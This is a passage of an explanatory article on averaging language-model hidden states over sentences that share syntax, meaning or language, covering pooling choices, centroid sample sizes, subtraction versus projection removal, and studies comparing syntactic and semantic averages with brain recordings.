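# Centroids of sentence vectors in language models: averaging hidden states over sentences that share structure or meaning, and what the method can show

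## What is a centroid of sentence vectors?

A centroid of sentence vectors is the average of the vectors that a language model computes for a group of sentences. Each vector is a list of numbers. The first number in the centroid is the average of the first numbers in all the vectors, the second is the average of the second numbers, and so on. Researchers choose sentences that share one property, such as a grammatical pattern or a meaning, but differ in most other ways. They then treat the centroid as the model's representation of that property.

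Averaging the vectors is simple and needs no training, which is much of the method's appeal. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how to apply it, starting with which of a model's many vectors to average.

### From a sentence to hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first splits a sentence such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" into tokens, the units of text in the model's vocabulary. It usually keeps a common word as one token and splits a rarer word into several. We assume here that each of the seven words is one token.

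Each token's starting vector is its row in a large table called the embedding matrix. In DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model with 671 billion parameters, the table has 129,280 rows of 7,168 numbers each, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). At this stage, "inn" has the same vector in every sentence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer changes them by addition, in two steps that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out. An attention block computes, for each position, a weighted sum of transformed vectors from that position and the earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector already there. A feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately and adds its output too:

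vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

So the vector at "inn" gradually takes in information from "traveler" and "stopped". The vector at "The" has no earlier words to draw on, so it stays the same however the sentence continues. This holds for decoder-only models, the kind behind today's chatbots; in some older models, attention runs in both directions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "inn" by one more matrix and turns the result into a probability for every possible next token, where a full stop would probably get a high one.

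A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector at its position after that layer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) define it as a running total, which starts with the token's embedding and adds whatever each attention and feed-forward block has contributed so far. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so our seven tokens produce 427 hidden states, or about three million numbers, none of which had a meaning assigned in advance.

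### One vector per sentence

To compare sentences, an experimenter fixes a layer and still has seven vectors where one would be convenient. There are three usual ways out.

One way to get a sentence vector is to keep the hidden state of the last token and ignore the rest. In a decoder-only model, only this position's vector can depend on the whole sentence, which is why it is the most common choice for text embeddings, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025). But developers train these models to predict the next token, and *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that nothing in this training turns the last state into a summary. One workaround, PromptEOL, puts the sentence inside a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word and takes the state at the end of that prompt, so that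 predicting the next token is nearly the same as summarising the sentence. The last state is also a bottleneck for information from early tokens. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives a bound on how strongly an early token can affect it, and this bound depends on a single number that can shrink quickly with more layers.

The alternative is to use several tokens, either by averaging their hidden states or by concatenating them, which means writing them one after another as a single long vector. Suppose a three-token sentence has the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1). Then

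- the last token gives (2, 1),
- the average gives (1, 1),
- concatenation gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 1).

Reversing the order of the three states leaves the average at (1, 1) but changes the concatenated vector to (2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0), because concatenation keeps word order and averaging discards it.

Averaging removes word order completely at the embedding layer, where "the fox chased the dog" and "the dog chased the fox" have exactly the same average. In later layers, though, the state at "fox" depends on the words before it, so individual states can carry traces of word order even though averaging discards their positions.

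Concatenation also has drawbacks. Vectors must have equal length to be compared, so every sentence has to contribute the same number of tokens, which can't exceed the length of the shortest sentence. The usual practice is to keep only the last N tokens. Even six tokens from DeepSeek-V3 make a vector of 43,008 numbers. The comparison also runs position by position, which works well for grammar as long as each position holds the same kind of word in both sentences. If the tokenizer splits a word in one sentence but not in the other, the positions no longer line up.

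Researchers must also make smaller choices, such as which tokens to include. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 ways of pooling token states, including an average over only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Papers also differ in how they treat final punctuation. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the hidden state at the closing punctuation mark as the vector for the whole statement. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) removes the last two tokens from every sentence, because these were consistently punctuation and would have made unrelated sentences look alike.

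### Overlap between vectors

Suppose three sentences have the two-dimensional vectors (2, 3), (2, −1) and (2, −2). Their centroid is (2, 0). The first entry is 2 in all three vectors, so it stays 2 in the centroid, while the second entry varies and its values happen to cancel. In real hidden states, what the sentences share lies along a direction spread over thousands of entries, and the rest cancels only approximately.

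Call the centroid c, and take a new sentence with the vector x = (3, 4). How much of c is there in x?

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the products: x · c = 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6. It is zero when two vectors are at right angles (orthogonal). It also grows with the length of the vectors. Singh (2024) gives this bias as the reason for moving on to the cosine in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of lecture slides. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths. Here x has length 5 and c has length 2, so the cosine is 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. Doubling c to (4, 0) doubles the dot product to 12 but leaves the cosine at 0.6.

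The projection of x onto c is the part of x that lies along c:

projection = ((x · c) / |c|²) c = (6 / 4) × (2, 0) = (3, 0)

where |c| is the length of c. Take that part away and (0, 4) is left, which is orthogonal to c. This operation is projection removal. Plain subtraction takes away the whole centroid instead and gives (3, 4) − (2, 0) = (1, 4), which still has something left along c. If the centroid were twice as long, projection removal would give the same answer as before and plain subtraction would overshoot to (−1, 4).

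The projection also gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the centroid's direction. The squared length of x is 25 and that of its projection is 9, so the share is 36 per cent, which is the square of the cosine.

### Which sentences go into the average

For grammar, researchers need sentences with the same structure and unrelated meanings, and part-of-speech tags give them a simple way to find or make such sentences. A part-of-speech tag labels a word by its grammatical category. The usual set for English comes from the Penn Treebank, a large corpus that linguists annotated by hand. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, pair our traveler with a fox:

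| Original sentence | Syntax twin | Tag | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | A | DT | determiner |
| weary | clever | JJ | adjective |
| traveler | fox | NN | singular noun |
| stopped | hid | VBD | verb, past tense |
| at | behind | IN | preposition |
| an | a | DT | determiner |
| inn | bush | NN | singular noun |

Both sentences have the POS template DT JJ NN VBD IN DT NN. A template approximates syntax and can miss part of it. For example, "She opened the door with a key" and "She liked the house with a garden" get the same tags, but "with a key" modifies "opened" and "with a garden" modifies "the house". Acevedo and his co-authors acknowledge this ambiguity but report that, in manual checks, each of their templates tended to produce a single structure.

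Averaging the vectors of many sentences that share a template gives a syntactic centroid. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) built such averages with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*. For the phrase "not very happy", they generated other phrases with the same structure, such as "dimly so true", and averaged the ninth-layer vectors across phrases. They averaged each word position separately, which gave one vector per word.

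For a centroid to capture meaning, the sentences averaged must have the same meaning but different wording. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni use translations into six languages, including Spanish, German, Arabic, Chinese and Turkish. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" becomes "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" in Spanish and "Wir müssen die Regeln sorgfältig beachten" in German. The sentence's semantic centroid is the average of the six translations' vectors, excluding the English original.

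A language centroid instead holds the language constant and lets the content vary. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, define it as the mean over a set of sentences in one language. Computing it often involves two averages, which are easy to confuse. *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2020) averages over the tokens of each sentence to get a sentence vector, then over 5,000 Wikipedia sentences in the language to get the centroid. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply the same two steps to models that take both images and text. In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, they average the hidden states over the tokens of each answer and then over 4,146 answers in each of eleven languages.

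The last kind of group consists of sentences with the same class label. Marks and Tegmark sort simple statements, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada", into true and false. Each class has a centroid, and they study the difference between the two centroids.

### Difference-in-means vectors and probes

A difference-in-means vector is the centroid of one class minus the centroid of the other. Suppose two true statements have the vectors (4, 1) and (2, 3), and their false counterparts have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The centroids are (3, 2) and (1, 2), and the difference is (2, 0). The second number is zero because both classes have the same average there. A single centroid includes everything its sentences have in common, even what is common to every English sentence in the dataset. Subtraction removes what the two averages share, but the result may still reflect differences between the classes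 other than the label the researchers intended.

With matched pairs, the same result can be read as the average of the pairwise differences. Here those differences are (3, 0) and (1, 0), and their average is again (2, 0). *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) states the general rule that, for equally weighted pairs, the difference of the averages equals the average of the differences.

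A difference-in-means vector can serve as a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a probe as a classifier trained to predict a property of the input, often a linguistic one, from a model's internal representations. A linear probe is defined by a direction w, and its score for a hidden state h is the dot product w · h. Researchers usually find w by optimisation. Marks and Tegmark instead use the difference-in-means vector as w and pass the score through the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They call this a mass-mean probe.

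In the example, it helps to first subtract the overall mean, (2, 2), from every vector. The true centroid is then (1, 0) and scores 2, which the logistic function converts to 0.88, and the false centroid scores −2, which becomes 0.12. Marks and Tegmark also define a version that corrects for how widely the statements vary within each class, for use on new data of the same kind as the training data. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a similar method that keeps the two centroids separate. Its score is the new vector's cosine similarity to one centroid minus its cosine similarity to the other.

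When a probe predicts a property well, the hidden states contain information about that property in a form that this kind of classifier can use. Belinkov cautions that the model itself may not use that information. Researchers use centroids to study what a sentence vector encodes, as they do with probes, but also to study whether the encoding is additive. For example, the vector (3, 4) might be the sum of (3, 0) for the grammar and (0, 4) for the content, in which case subtracting the right centroid would remove the grammar and leave the content unchanged. But a network could also combine the two in another way, for instance by rotating the content part by an angle that depends on the grammar, and then there would be no fixed grammar vector to subtract. Caucheteux and colleagues assume the additive form when they build their averages, and Acevedo, Laio and Baroni test it in DeepSeek-V3 by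 removing centroids and measuring which sentences still resemble each other.

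## Why should an average keep what sentences share and lose the rest?

The usual answer is a small model that Caucheteux and colleagues set out when they introduced syntactic averaging. They write the vector x of any sentence with a given syntax as a sum:

x = s + z

The shared part s is identical for every sentence with that syntax. The rest, z, changes from sentence to sentence and covers everything else, above all what the sentence is about. They treat z as a random draw whose mean is zero. The centroid of k such sentences is then

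c = s + (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / k

By the law of large numbers, the second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, so c approaches s. For the toy vectors (2, 3), (2, −1) and (2, −2), s is (2, 0) and the remainders are (0, 3), (0, −1) and (0, −2), which happen to cancel exactly. The same reasoning works for semantic centroids with the roles reversed, where s is the meaning that the translations share and z is what each language's wording adds.

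### What the model assumes

Additivity is the strongest assumption, and computing a centroid doesn't test it, because any set of vectors has an average. Suppose a network puts the content of sentences with structure A on the first axis, as (3, 0), (−3, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the content of sentences with structure B on the second, as (0, 3), (0, −3), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A single vector is enough to tell which structure a sentence has, but both centroids are (0, 0), so averaging loses the information about structure that it was meant to keep.

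In milder failures, the centroid fits some sentences in the group and not others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures fit for difference-in-means vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to steer a model's output. It takes the difference within each matched pair of examples, computes its cosine with the average difference, and averages these cosines. A high value means that one vector represents the whole group well. A low value is harder to interpret, because it could mean that there is no common vector or just that z is large compared with s.

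If we define s as the average over all possible sentences with a given syntax, what remains after subtracting s averages to zero automatically. But s may contain more than syntax, because a template can also favour certain meanings. Acevedo and colleagues, for example, use "You could neatly arrange the items" and "We should fairly distribute the tasks" for one template. Both are about people handling several things with some care, and it is hard to fill a pattern of pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb and plural noun without ending up near that meaning. Averaging doesn't cancel this shared content, so it stays in the centroid and can be mistaken for syntax.

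The sentences also have to be independent draws. Suppose the rests have an expected squared length of 4 and the dot product of any two averages 0.4, perhaps because whoever wrote the sentences kept returning to the same themes. The averaged rest of 100 sentences then has an expected squared length of about 0.44, compared with 0.04 if the sentences were independent. About nine independent sentences would also give 0.44, and adding more sentences with the same overlap could never bring the figure below 0.4, the value for ten independent sentences.

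### How many sentences does a centroid need?

Suppose now that the assumptions hold. Let s have a squared length of 1 and z an expected squared length of 4, with z always orthogonal to s. The dot product of the centroid with s is 1 for any k, while the centroid's expected squared length is 1 + 4/k. The cosine between them is therefore about

1 / √(1 + 4/k)

| Sentences averaged | Squared length of what is left of z | Cosine with the shared part | Cosine between two centroids from separate sentences |
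|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Averaging five sentences, the minimum per template in the DeepSeek-V3 study, already does much better than using one, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.07. The ratio of 4 to 1 is invented, though. If the rest were ten times as large in squared length, every row would need ten times as many sentences for the same result.

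The 1/k in the formula doesn't depend on the toy numbers. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the same rate for a difference-in-means vector. When one group of examples is fixed and the other contains N independent random examples, the vector's total variance falls in proportion to 1/N.

We can measure the last column in practice by splitting the sentences into two halves, computing a centroid from each, and taking the cosine between them. We can't measure the third column, because we don't know s, but under the model the split-half cosine is roughly the square of the cosine between either centroid and s. A split-half cosine of 0.71 therefore implies that each half's centroid has a cosine of about 0.85 with the shared part.

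Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives the corresponding formula for difference-in-means vectors and checks it on real activations. The vector there is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless instructions, with 256 prompts of each kind, in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Varshney writes the expected split-half cosine as

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

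Here n is the number of prompts per class, d is the number of entries in a vector, and ρ is the distance between the two class means divided by the typical spread of a single entry within a class. At the six layers tested, the measured split-half cosines ranged from 0.978 to 0.994, and the formula matched each one to within 0.0008.

These numbers also show how large the rest can be in a real model. The squared distance between the class means was between 0.7 and 2.4 times the expected squared deviation of a single prompt from its class mean, well above the 1 to 4 ratio in the table. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and differ in much besides harm, so we have no reason to expect two grammatical templates to be as far apart.

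Varshney's larger complaint is about researchers who report a cosine without the sample size. One study reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions (difference-in-means vectors of the same kind) of a full-precision model and a compressed copy. Varshney estimates that two measurements within a single model of that size would have a cosine between 0.958 and 0.984 with 100 prompts per class, and 0.996 or above with 1,024. Because the study didn't give the sample size for its cosine, 0.996 could be better agreement than sampling error alone would predict, or slightly worse.

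Averaging also helps on a measure that doesn't use cosines. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning*, predicted people's brain responses to sentences from language-model vectors of paraphrases. They generated 70 paraphrases of each sentence and averaged the vectors of between 5 and 70 of them. Averages over five or fewer predicted the responses worse than the original sentence's vector did. Prediction improved steadily as they added paraphrases, and was at times better than with the original vector.

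They did the same with images generated from each sentence, adding them to the average in order from the best match to the worst. Prediction improved sharply, levelled off and eventually got worse. A poor match contains little of what the group shares, so adding it to enlarge the group can make the average less useful.

### What never averages out

Now add a third part, g, which is also the same for every sentence in the group but has nothing to do with syntax:

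x = s + g + z

The centroid converges on s + g as more sentences are averaged. If g has a squared length of 9 and is orthogonal to the other parts, the cosine between the centroid and s is 0.30 with five sentences and 0.316 with either 100 or a million. Adding sentences can't remove g, because every sentence in the group contains it.

Including g improves the split-half result, even though it makes the centroid less informative about syntax. Two centroids from separate sets of five sentences have an expected cosine of 0.56 without g and 0.93 with it. Reproducibility therefore can't show that the centroid represents the intended property.

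*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports directions in a speech model for emotions such as anger and surprise, built from recordings of ten speakers. Averaging over the speakers did not remove their voices, because the same ten people had recorded every emotion and so their voices went into every average. When the researchers built each direction from a different half of the speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared.

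Changing the speakers worked because speaker and emotion can vary separately. With POS templates, some properties can't be separated this way. Every sentence that fits a seven-tag template has seven words, so the template's centroid includes whatever the model encodes about that length, no matter which sentences are chosen. To attribute the centroid to syntax, researchers have to account for length in some other way, as Caucheteux and her co-authors had to do in 2021.

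### The first syntactic averages

When people listen to a story in a scanner and a language model processes the same text, a linear function of the model's hidden states can predict part of the listeners' brain activity. Caucheteux and colleagues wanted to know how much of this predictive power came from syntax and how much from meaning, so they needed vectors that contained only the syntax of each sentence.

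They first ran each sentence in the stories through a dependency parser, a program that works out which word depends on which and in what role. They then replaced every word with a random one that had the same part of speech and role. For instance, they replaced a singular noun that was the subject of its verb with another singular noun that could be a subject. The replacements came from a corpus of about 58,000 words from Wikipedia and the story transcripts.

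Random replacement often breaks grammar, so the researchers ran the results through a correction program. They then discarded any sentence whose length or parts of speech no longer matched the original. Since sentences with the same parts of speech can still differ in structure, they also parsed the new sentences and measured the distance between every pair of words in each parse tree. They kept the sentences whose distances correlated best with those in the original tree. For 95 per cent of the generated sentences, the correlation was above 0.9.

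For each target, the researchers averaged GPT-2's vectors word by word across ten synthetic sentences, excluding the target itself. They chose layer 9 of 12 because earlier work had found that the model's middle layers were best at encoding complex syntax and meaning.

To check whether ten sentences were enough, they compared the average of k sentences with the average of k − 1 and found that the cosine levelled off at about eight. This is a weak test, since the two averages have all but one of their sentences in common. Even random vectors of equal length with no shared part would give a cosine of about 0.95 at k = 10. In the toy example above, the cosine would be 0.98, even though the centroid's cosine with s is only 0.85. Comparing averages from two separate sets of ten sentences would have been much more informative.

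They also tested what the averages contained. On 100 Wikipedia sentences, about 2,800 words, they trained linear models to predict five properties of each word, once from GPT-2's ordinary vectors and once from the averages:

| Property of the word | From ordinary vectors | From syntactic averages |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | yes | yes |
| Depth of the syntactic tree | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | no |
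| Word embedding (a standard vector for its meaning) | yes | no |
| Semantic category, such as animal or tool | yes | no |

The two rows for syntax show that averaging preserved syntactic information. The last three rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because the synthetic sentences don't contain the original word. The average can therefore reflect that word's meaning only as far as its part of speech and grammatical role indicate it. The result does show that this indirect information is too slight for a linear model to use. But two of the three properties overlap, because a classifier assigned most of the semantic categories from the word embeddings. All three also concern single words, so the test doesn't show whether the averages contain anything about the meaning of whole sentences.

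### Syntax and meaning in the brain

The brain data came from a public collection of functional MRI recordings, which track blood flow as a sign of neural activity, of 345 people listening to 27 spoken English stories. The stories lasted between 3 and 56 minutes. Caucheteux and colleagues averaged the recordings of everyone who had heard the same story. For each small block of brain tissue (a voxel), they fitted a linear model that predicted the signal from GPT-2's vectors, then tested it on a held-out stretch of about two and a half minutes. They repeated this 100 times with different stretches. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and actual signals.

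They used the score of the syntactic averages as the score for syntax. To find the part of it that goes beyond the grammatical category of single words, they compared averages from layer 9 with averages from the embedding layer, where context has had no effect yet. For meaning, they subtracted the score of the syntactic averages from the score of GPT-2's ordinary vectors. All of these scores measured the improvement over what simple features of the sound, such as words per second, could already predict.

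Syntax improved the predictions across both temporal lobes and the lower frontal cortex. The gains from meaning were equally widespread and peaked in the cingulate, supramarginal and middle-frontal areas. Caucheteux and her co-authors concluded that syntax and meaning share a distributed neural substrate, whereas many earlier studies had placed syntax in a few specialised regions.

The ten synthetic sentences all match the target's length, so shared length rather than shared syntax could explain why their average predicts brain activity. But when fed to GPT-2, random Wikipedia sentences of the same lengths as those in the stories predicted brain activity less well than the syntactic averages, as did random words from the same story. Shuffling the words of the original sentences also lowered scores relative to the main analysis, so the results depend on more than which words occur. The pattern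 held at every layer of GPT-2 and, with somewhat lower scores, in five other models.

These controls deal well with length, but they don't show that syntax and meaning use the same neurons, since a voxel contains many neurons and could easily include two separate populations.

### Meaning as whatever is left over

The method builds an average for syntax but none for meaning. Caucheteux and colleagues define semantics as what remains after they remove syntax, a definition they admit is "very coarse". Emotional tone and writing style therefore count as semantics, even though neither has to refer to anything in the world.

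Subtracting the centroid from a sentence vector also adds noise, because it leaves z minus the average of ten other sentences' rests. In the toy example, the result has an expected squared length of 4.4, of which 0.4 comes from the unrelated content of those ten sentences. The remainder also includes anything that depends jointly on structure and words, because such content differs between sentences with the same syntax.

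The brain scores have a similar problem. Suppose syntax alone scores 0.10 and the full vectors score 0.15. Subtraction then gives meaning a score of 0.05, even if purely semantic vectors would have scored 0.12 by themselves, because it credits syntax with everything that both could predict. Noise in the syntactic averages has the opposite effect, since it lowers their score and so raises the score for meaning. It is hard to say which error is larger. Acevedo and his co-authors avoid the issue by building a separate centroid for meaning from translations.

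For *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) trained one GPT-2 on text reduced to its content words and another on text in which grammatical labels replaced the words. They then used both to predict the brain activity of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Each model alone predicted activity across a wide network, much as in 2021. When the researchers measured what each model added to the other's predictions, the contribution of meaning stayed widespread, but that of syntax shrank to a few regions, mainly in the upper temporal lobe and the inferior frontal gyrus. The 2021 map of syntax was therefore probably broad in good part because syntax and meaning share information.

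Other results are consistent with this. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, reused their averaging method to estimate how far ahead listeners' brains predict words. Syntactic predictions reached about five words ahead and were confined to superior temporal and left frontal areas, while semantic ones reached about eight words ahead and involved a distributed network. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, altered 627 sentences before giving them to a larger GPT-2. The model's match with brain activity depended mainly on the content words, and much less on word order or function words. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) splits hidden states into thousands of features. Removing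 the semantic features cut the explained share of brain activity by 0.14. Removing the syntactic ones cut it by 0.02, less than the 0.05 lost by removing random features.

These objections apply to the conclusion about the brain, not to averaging as a way to isolate syntax. But one finding by Pasquiou and colleagues does bear on the additive model, which treats a sentence vector as a syntactic part plus a semantic part. A GPT-2 trained on the full text predicted brain activity better than the concatenated syntactic and semantic vectors did. If the additive model were right, the concatenated vectors should have contained everything useful. The same comparison with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, showed no such gain. This suggests that processing words in context creates information that depends on structure and meaning together. Part of the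 gain may have a simpler cause, though. Reducing the text to content words also erased the difference between "A or B" and "A and B", so the semantic model was trained on text that had already lost some of its meaning.

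## How does removing a centroid change which sentences look similar?

Researchers usually remove the centroid from each sentence vector and check which sentences still look similar. The result depends on how they remove it as well as on the model. Some methods make unrelated sentences look similar, and others make sentences look less similar whatever the centroid represents. So it helps to know first what each method does to the vectors of unrelated sentences.

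| Operation | New vector | What it takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the global mean g | x − g | the same vector from every sentence |
| Plain subtraction of a group's centroid c | x − c | the same vector from every sentence in the group |
| Projection removal | x − ((x · c) / (c · c)) c | a multiple of c that differs from sentence to sentence |

### Moving every vector by the same amount

Suppose four sentences have the vectors (5, 1), (5, −1), (4, 0) and (6, 0). Their global mean is (5, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

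Subtracting the mean g doesn't change the distances between the sentence vectors, because g cancels: (x − g) − (y − g) = x − y. It does change the cosines. All six pairs had a cosine of at least 0.92 before, and afterwards every cosine is either 0 or −1. For example, (4, 0) and (6, 0) are 2 apart before and after, but their cosine goes from 1 to −1. Cosines measure angles from the origin, and points that are close together but far from the origin all lie in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the mean puts the origin in the middle of the points, so they lie in different directions from it.

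Removing the mean can also change which vectors are nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbours of (4, 0) by distance are (5, 1) and (5, −1), but its nearest neighbour by cosine is (6, 0). After we remove the mean, the nearest neighbours by cosine are the same as those by distance.

Removing a centroid can change neighbourhood similarity, the score that Acevedo and colleagues use. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far nearest neighbours in one set of vectors are also near neighbours in a matched set, such as paraphrases of the same sentences. Acevedo and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 before measuring distances. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so ranking neighbours by distance is the same as ranking them by cosine, and a shift common to all vectors before scaling can change that ranking. They say a common shift can't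 affect the score because it depends only on the ranking of distances, but that is true of raw vectors, not of vectors scaled this way.

In real models the shift is large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computes a centroid for each token type in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, then averages these centroids. In GPT-2's last layer, this average has a length of 379, and the distance from it to a typical token's centroid is about 0.3 times that length. If the centroids' deviations from the average are unrelated to each other, the centroids of two arbitrary token types would have a cosine of about 1 / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.92. In Gemma-2's deeper layers the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7, which gives a cosine of roughly 0.7.

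For models that output vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is the squared length of the global mean, if we count each vector's pair with itself. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) examines five such models, whose means have lengths from 0.19 to 0.85. Two random sentences therefore have an average cosine of about 0.04 in one model and 0.72 in another, so a cosine of 0.7 could indicate a close match or no match, depending on the model.

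### Subtract or project?

Projection removal can change the distances between vectors, unlike plain subtraction. With c = (5, 0), projection removal turns two of the four vectors above, (4, 0) and (6, 0), into (0, 0). The distance of 2 between them disappears because they differed only along c.

Projection removal has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the length of c. Ren and colleagues argue that this makes it less sensitive to error in the estimated mean. Subtraction passes the whole error on to every vector, while projection removal approximately cancels the part that lies along the mean, leaving only the part perpendicular to it. In their tests with the global mean on 38 embedding models, projection removal beat subtraction on retrieval in 35 models and on classification in 23.

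In the five models examined closely, however, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on average. The choice of method seems to matter little when we subtract the same mean from every vector, but it matters much more when we subtract different centroids from different sentences' vectors.

### Similarity that subtraction creates

Two sentences with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Subtracting the centroid (0, 0, 2) from both gives (1, 0, −2) and (0, 1, −2). Their dot product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is now 4/5 = 0.8. The cosine rises because neither original vector had a component along the centroid, so subtraction gave both the same new component, (0, 0, −2), which makes up most of each resulting vector.

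Projection removal leaves both vectors unchanged because x · c is 0, so their cosine stays at 0. It can still raise the cosine of two vectors that point in opposite directions along c. For example, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) start with a cosine of −0.5 and end with 0. The cosine rises because projection removal deletes a real difference between the vectors, never because it adds a common part.

Acevedo and colleagues show the artefact in DeepSeek-V3. They paired English sentences with English paraphrases and subtracted the vector of the sentence's Spanish translation from both members of each pair. In the first layers, this strongly raised the similarity between sentences and paraphrases. Removing only the component along the Spanish vector barely changed the similarity, because the English vectors have almost no component in that direction.

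The artefact arises indirectly here, because neighbourhood similarity never compares a sentence directly with its own paraphrase. If the Spanish translations of two sentences are close together, subtracting each translation from its English sentence brings the two English sentences closer to each other. Subtracting the translations from the two paraphrases does the same. Both sets take on the neighbourhoods of the Spanish set, which makes them agree with each other. Subtracting a single vector from every sentence couldn't do this, because that vector contains no information about which sentences belong near each other.

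The effect was smaller but still present when they subtracted the full semantic centroid of six translations. Averaging probably cancels much of what is specific to each translation, which leaves a shorter vector to add by mistake. In their main experiments, they remove projections.

### When a centroid contains the sentences it is taken from

Another artefact has the opposite sign. Suppose we average five sentence vectors and then subtract the average from those same five. The results add up to zero, whatever the sentences were. The squared length of their sum is therefore also zero, and we can expand it into the squared lengths of the five vectors plus the dot products of all 20 ordered pairs. If each vector has length r, then

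5r² + 20r² × (average cosine) = 0

and the average cosine is −0.25. For n vectors of equal length it is −1/(n − 1). With two sentences this is −1: subtracting their midpoint always leaves two exactly opposite vectors.

Abrahao (2026) proves the general identity in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and calls it an accounting identity. Researchers had taken average cosines near −1/(n − 1) between class means as evidence that language models learn to space their categories evenly. Abrahao shows that centring alone produces this value, and withdraws evidence of this kind that appeared in an earlier version of the work.

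An experimenter who removes a template's centroid from the very sentences in it will thus see their similarity fall, even if the template has no effect on the model at all. Projection removal doesn't help. To see this, imagine sentences whose vectors all have length 1 and are all at right angles, so that they share nothing and every cosine is 0. Removing a centroid of five sentences gives these cosines:

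| Centroid computed from | Plain subtraction | Projection removal |
|---|---|---|
| the same five sentences | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| five other sentences | 0.17 | 0 |

The similarity stays the same only if we compute the centroid from other sentences (a held-out centroid) and remove it by projection. Subtracting the held-out centroid, rather than projecting it out, adds those sentences' unrelated content to every vector, as in the Spanish example.

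The safe combination, projection removal with a held-out centroid, can remove too little when the centroid averages only a few sentences. In the toy model from the last section, two sentences with the same syntax have a cosine of 0.2. Removing a centroid of five sentences lowers this only to about 0.1, because the centroid still contains unrelated content and so points partly in the wrong direction. With 100 sentences, the cosine falls below 0.01. If some similarity remains after the removal, the group may have been too small.

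Acevedo and colleagues compute each sentence's centroids without using that sentence. The centroids for the original sentences come from their syntax twins, and the centroids for the twins come from the originals. The semantic centroid includes neither the original nor its paraphrase. This method works for neighbourhood similarity, which compares distances within each set, but it would not work for a direct cosine between a sentence and its twin, because the centroid subtracted from the sentence includes the twin.

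The artefact shrinks as groups grow, and for 2,000 sentences −1/(n − 1) is only −0.0005. But the identity still limits what an average cosine near zero can show. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) groups the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, into clusters and compares the cluster centroids. Their average cosine fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when the researchers first subtracted the mean activation. The value of 0.362 is good evidence of a common shift, but 0.002 is weak evidence that the centroids point evenly in all directions, because almost any large set of vectors has an average cosine near zero after centring.

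### Centring each language

Grouping sentences by language is a convenient real case for these operations, because there is plenty of text to average and translations provide sentences with the same meaning in different groups.

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, proposed that a sentence vector in multilingual BERT, an older model that covers 104 languages, has one part that identifies the language and another that captures the meaning. If the first part is much the same across sentences in a language, subtracting that language's centroid should remove it, by the same reasoning as for syntactic centroids. Function words and other frequent features of the language should dominate the language centroid.

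To test this, they trained a linear classifier on Wikipedia text to identify a sentence's language from its vector, and checked whether translations became easier to find.

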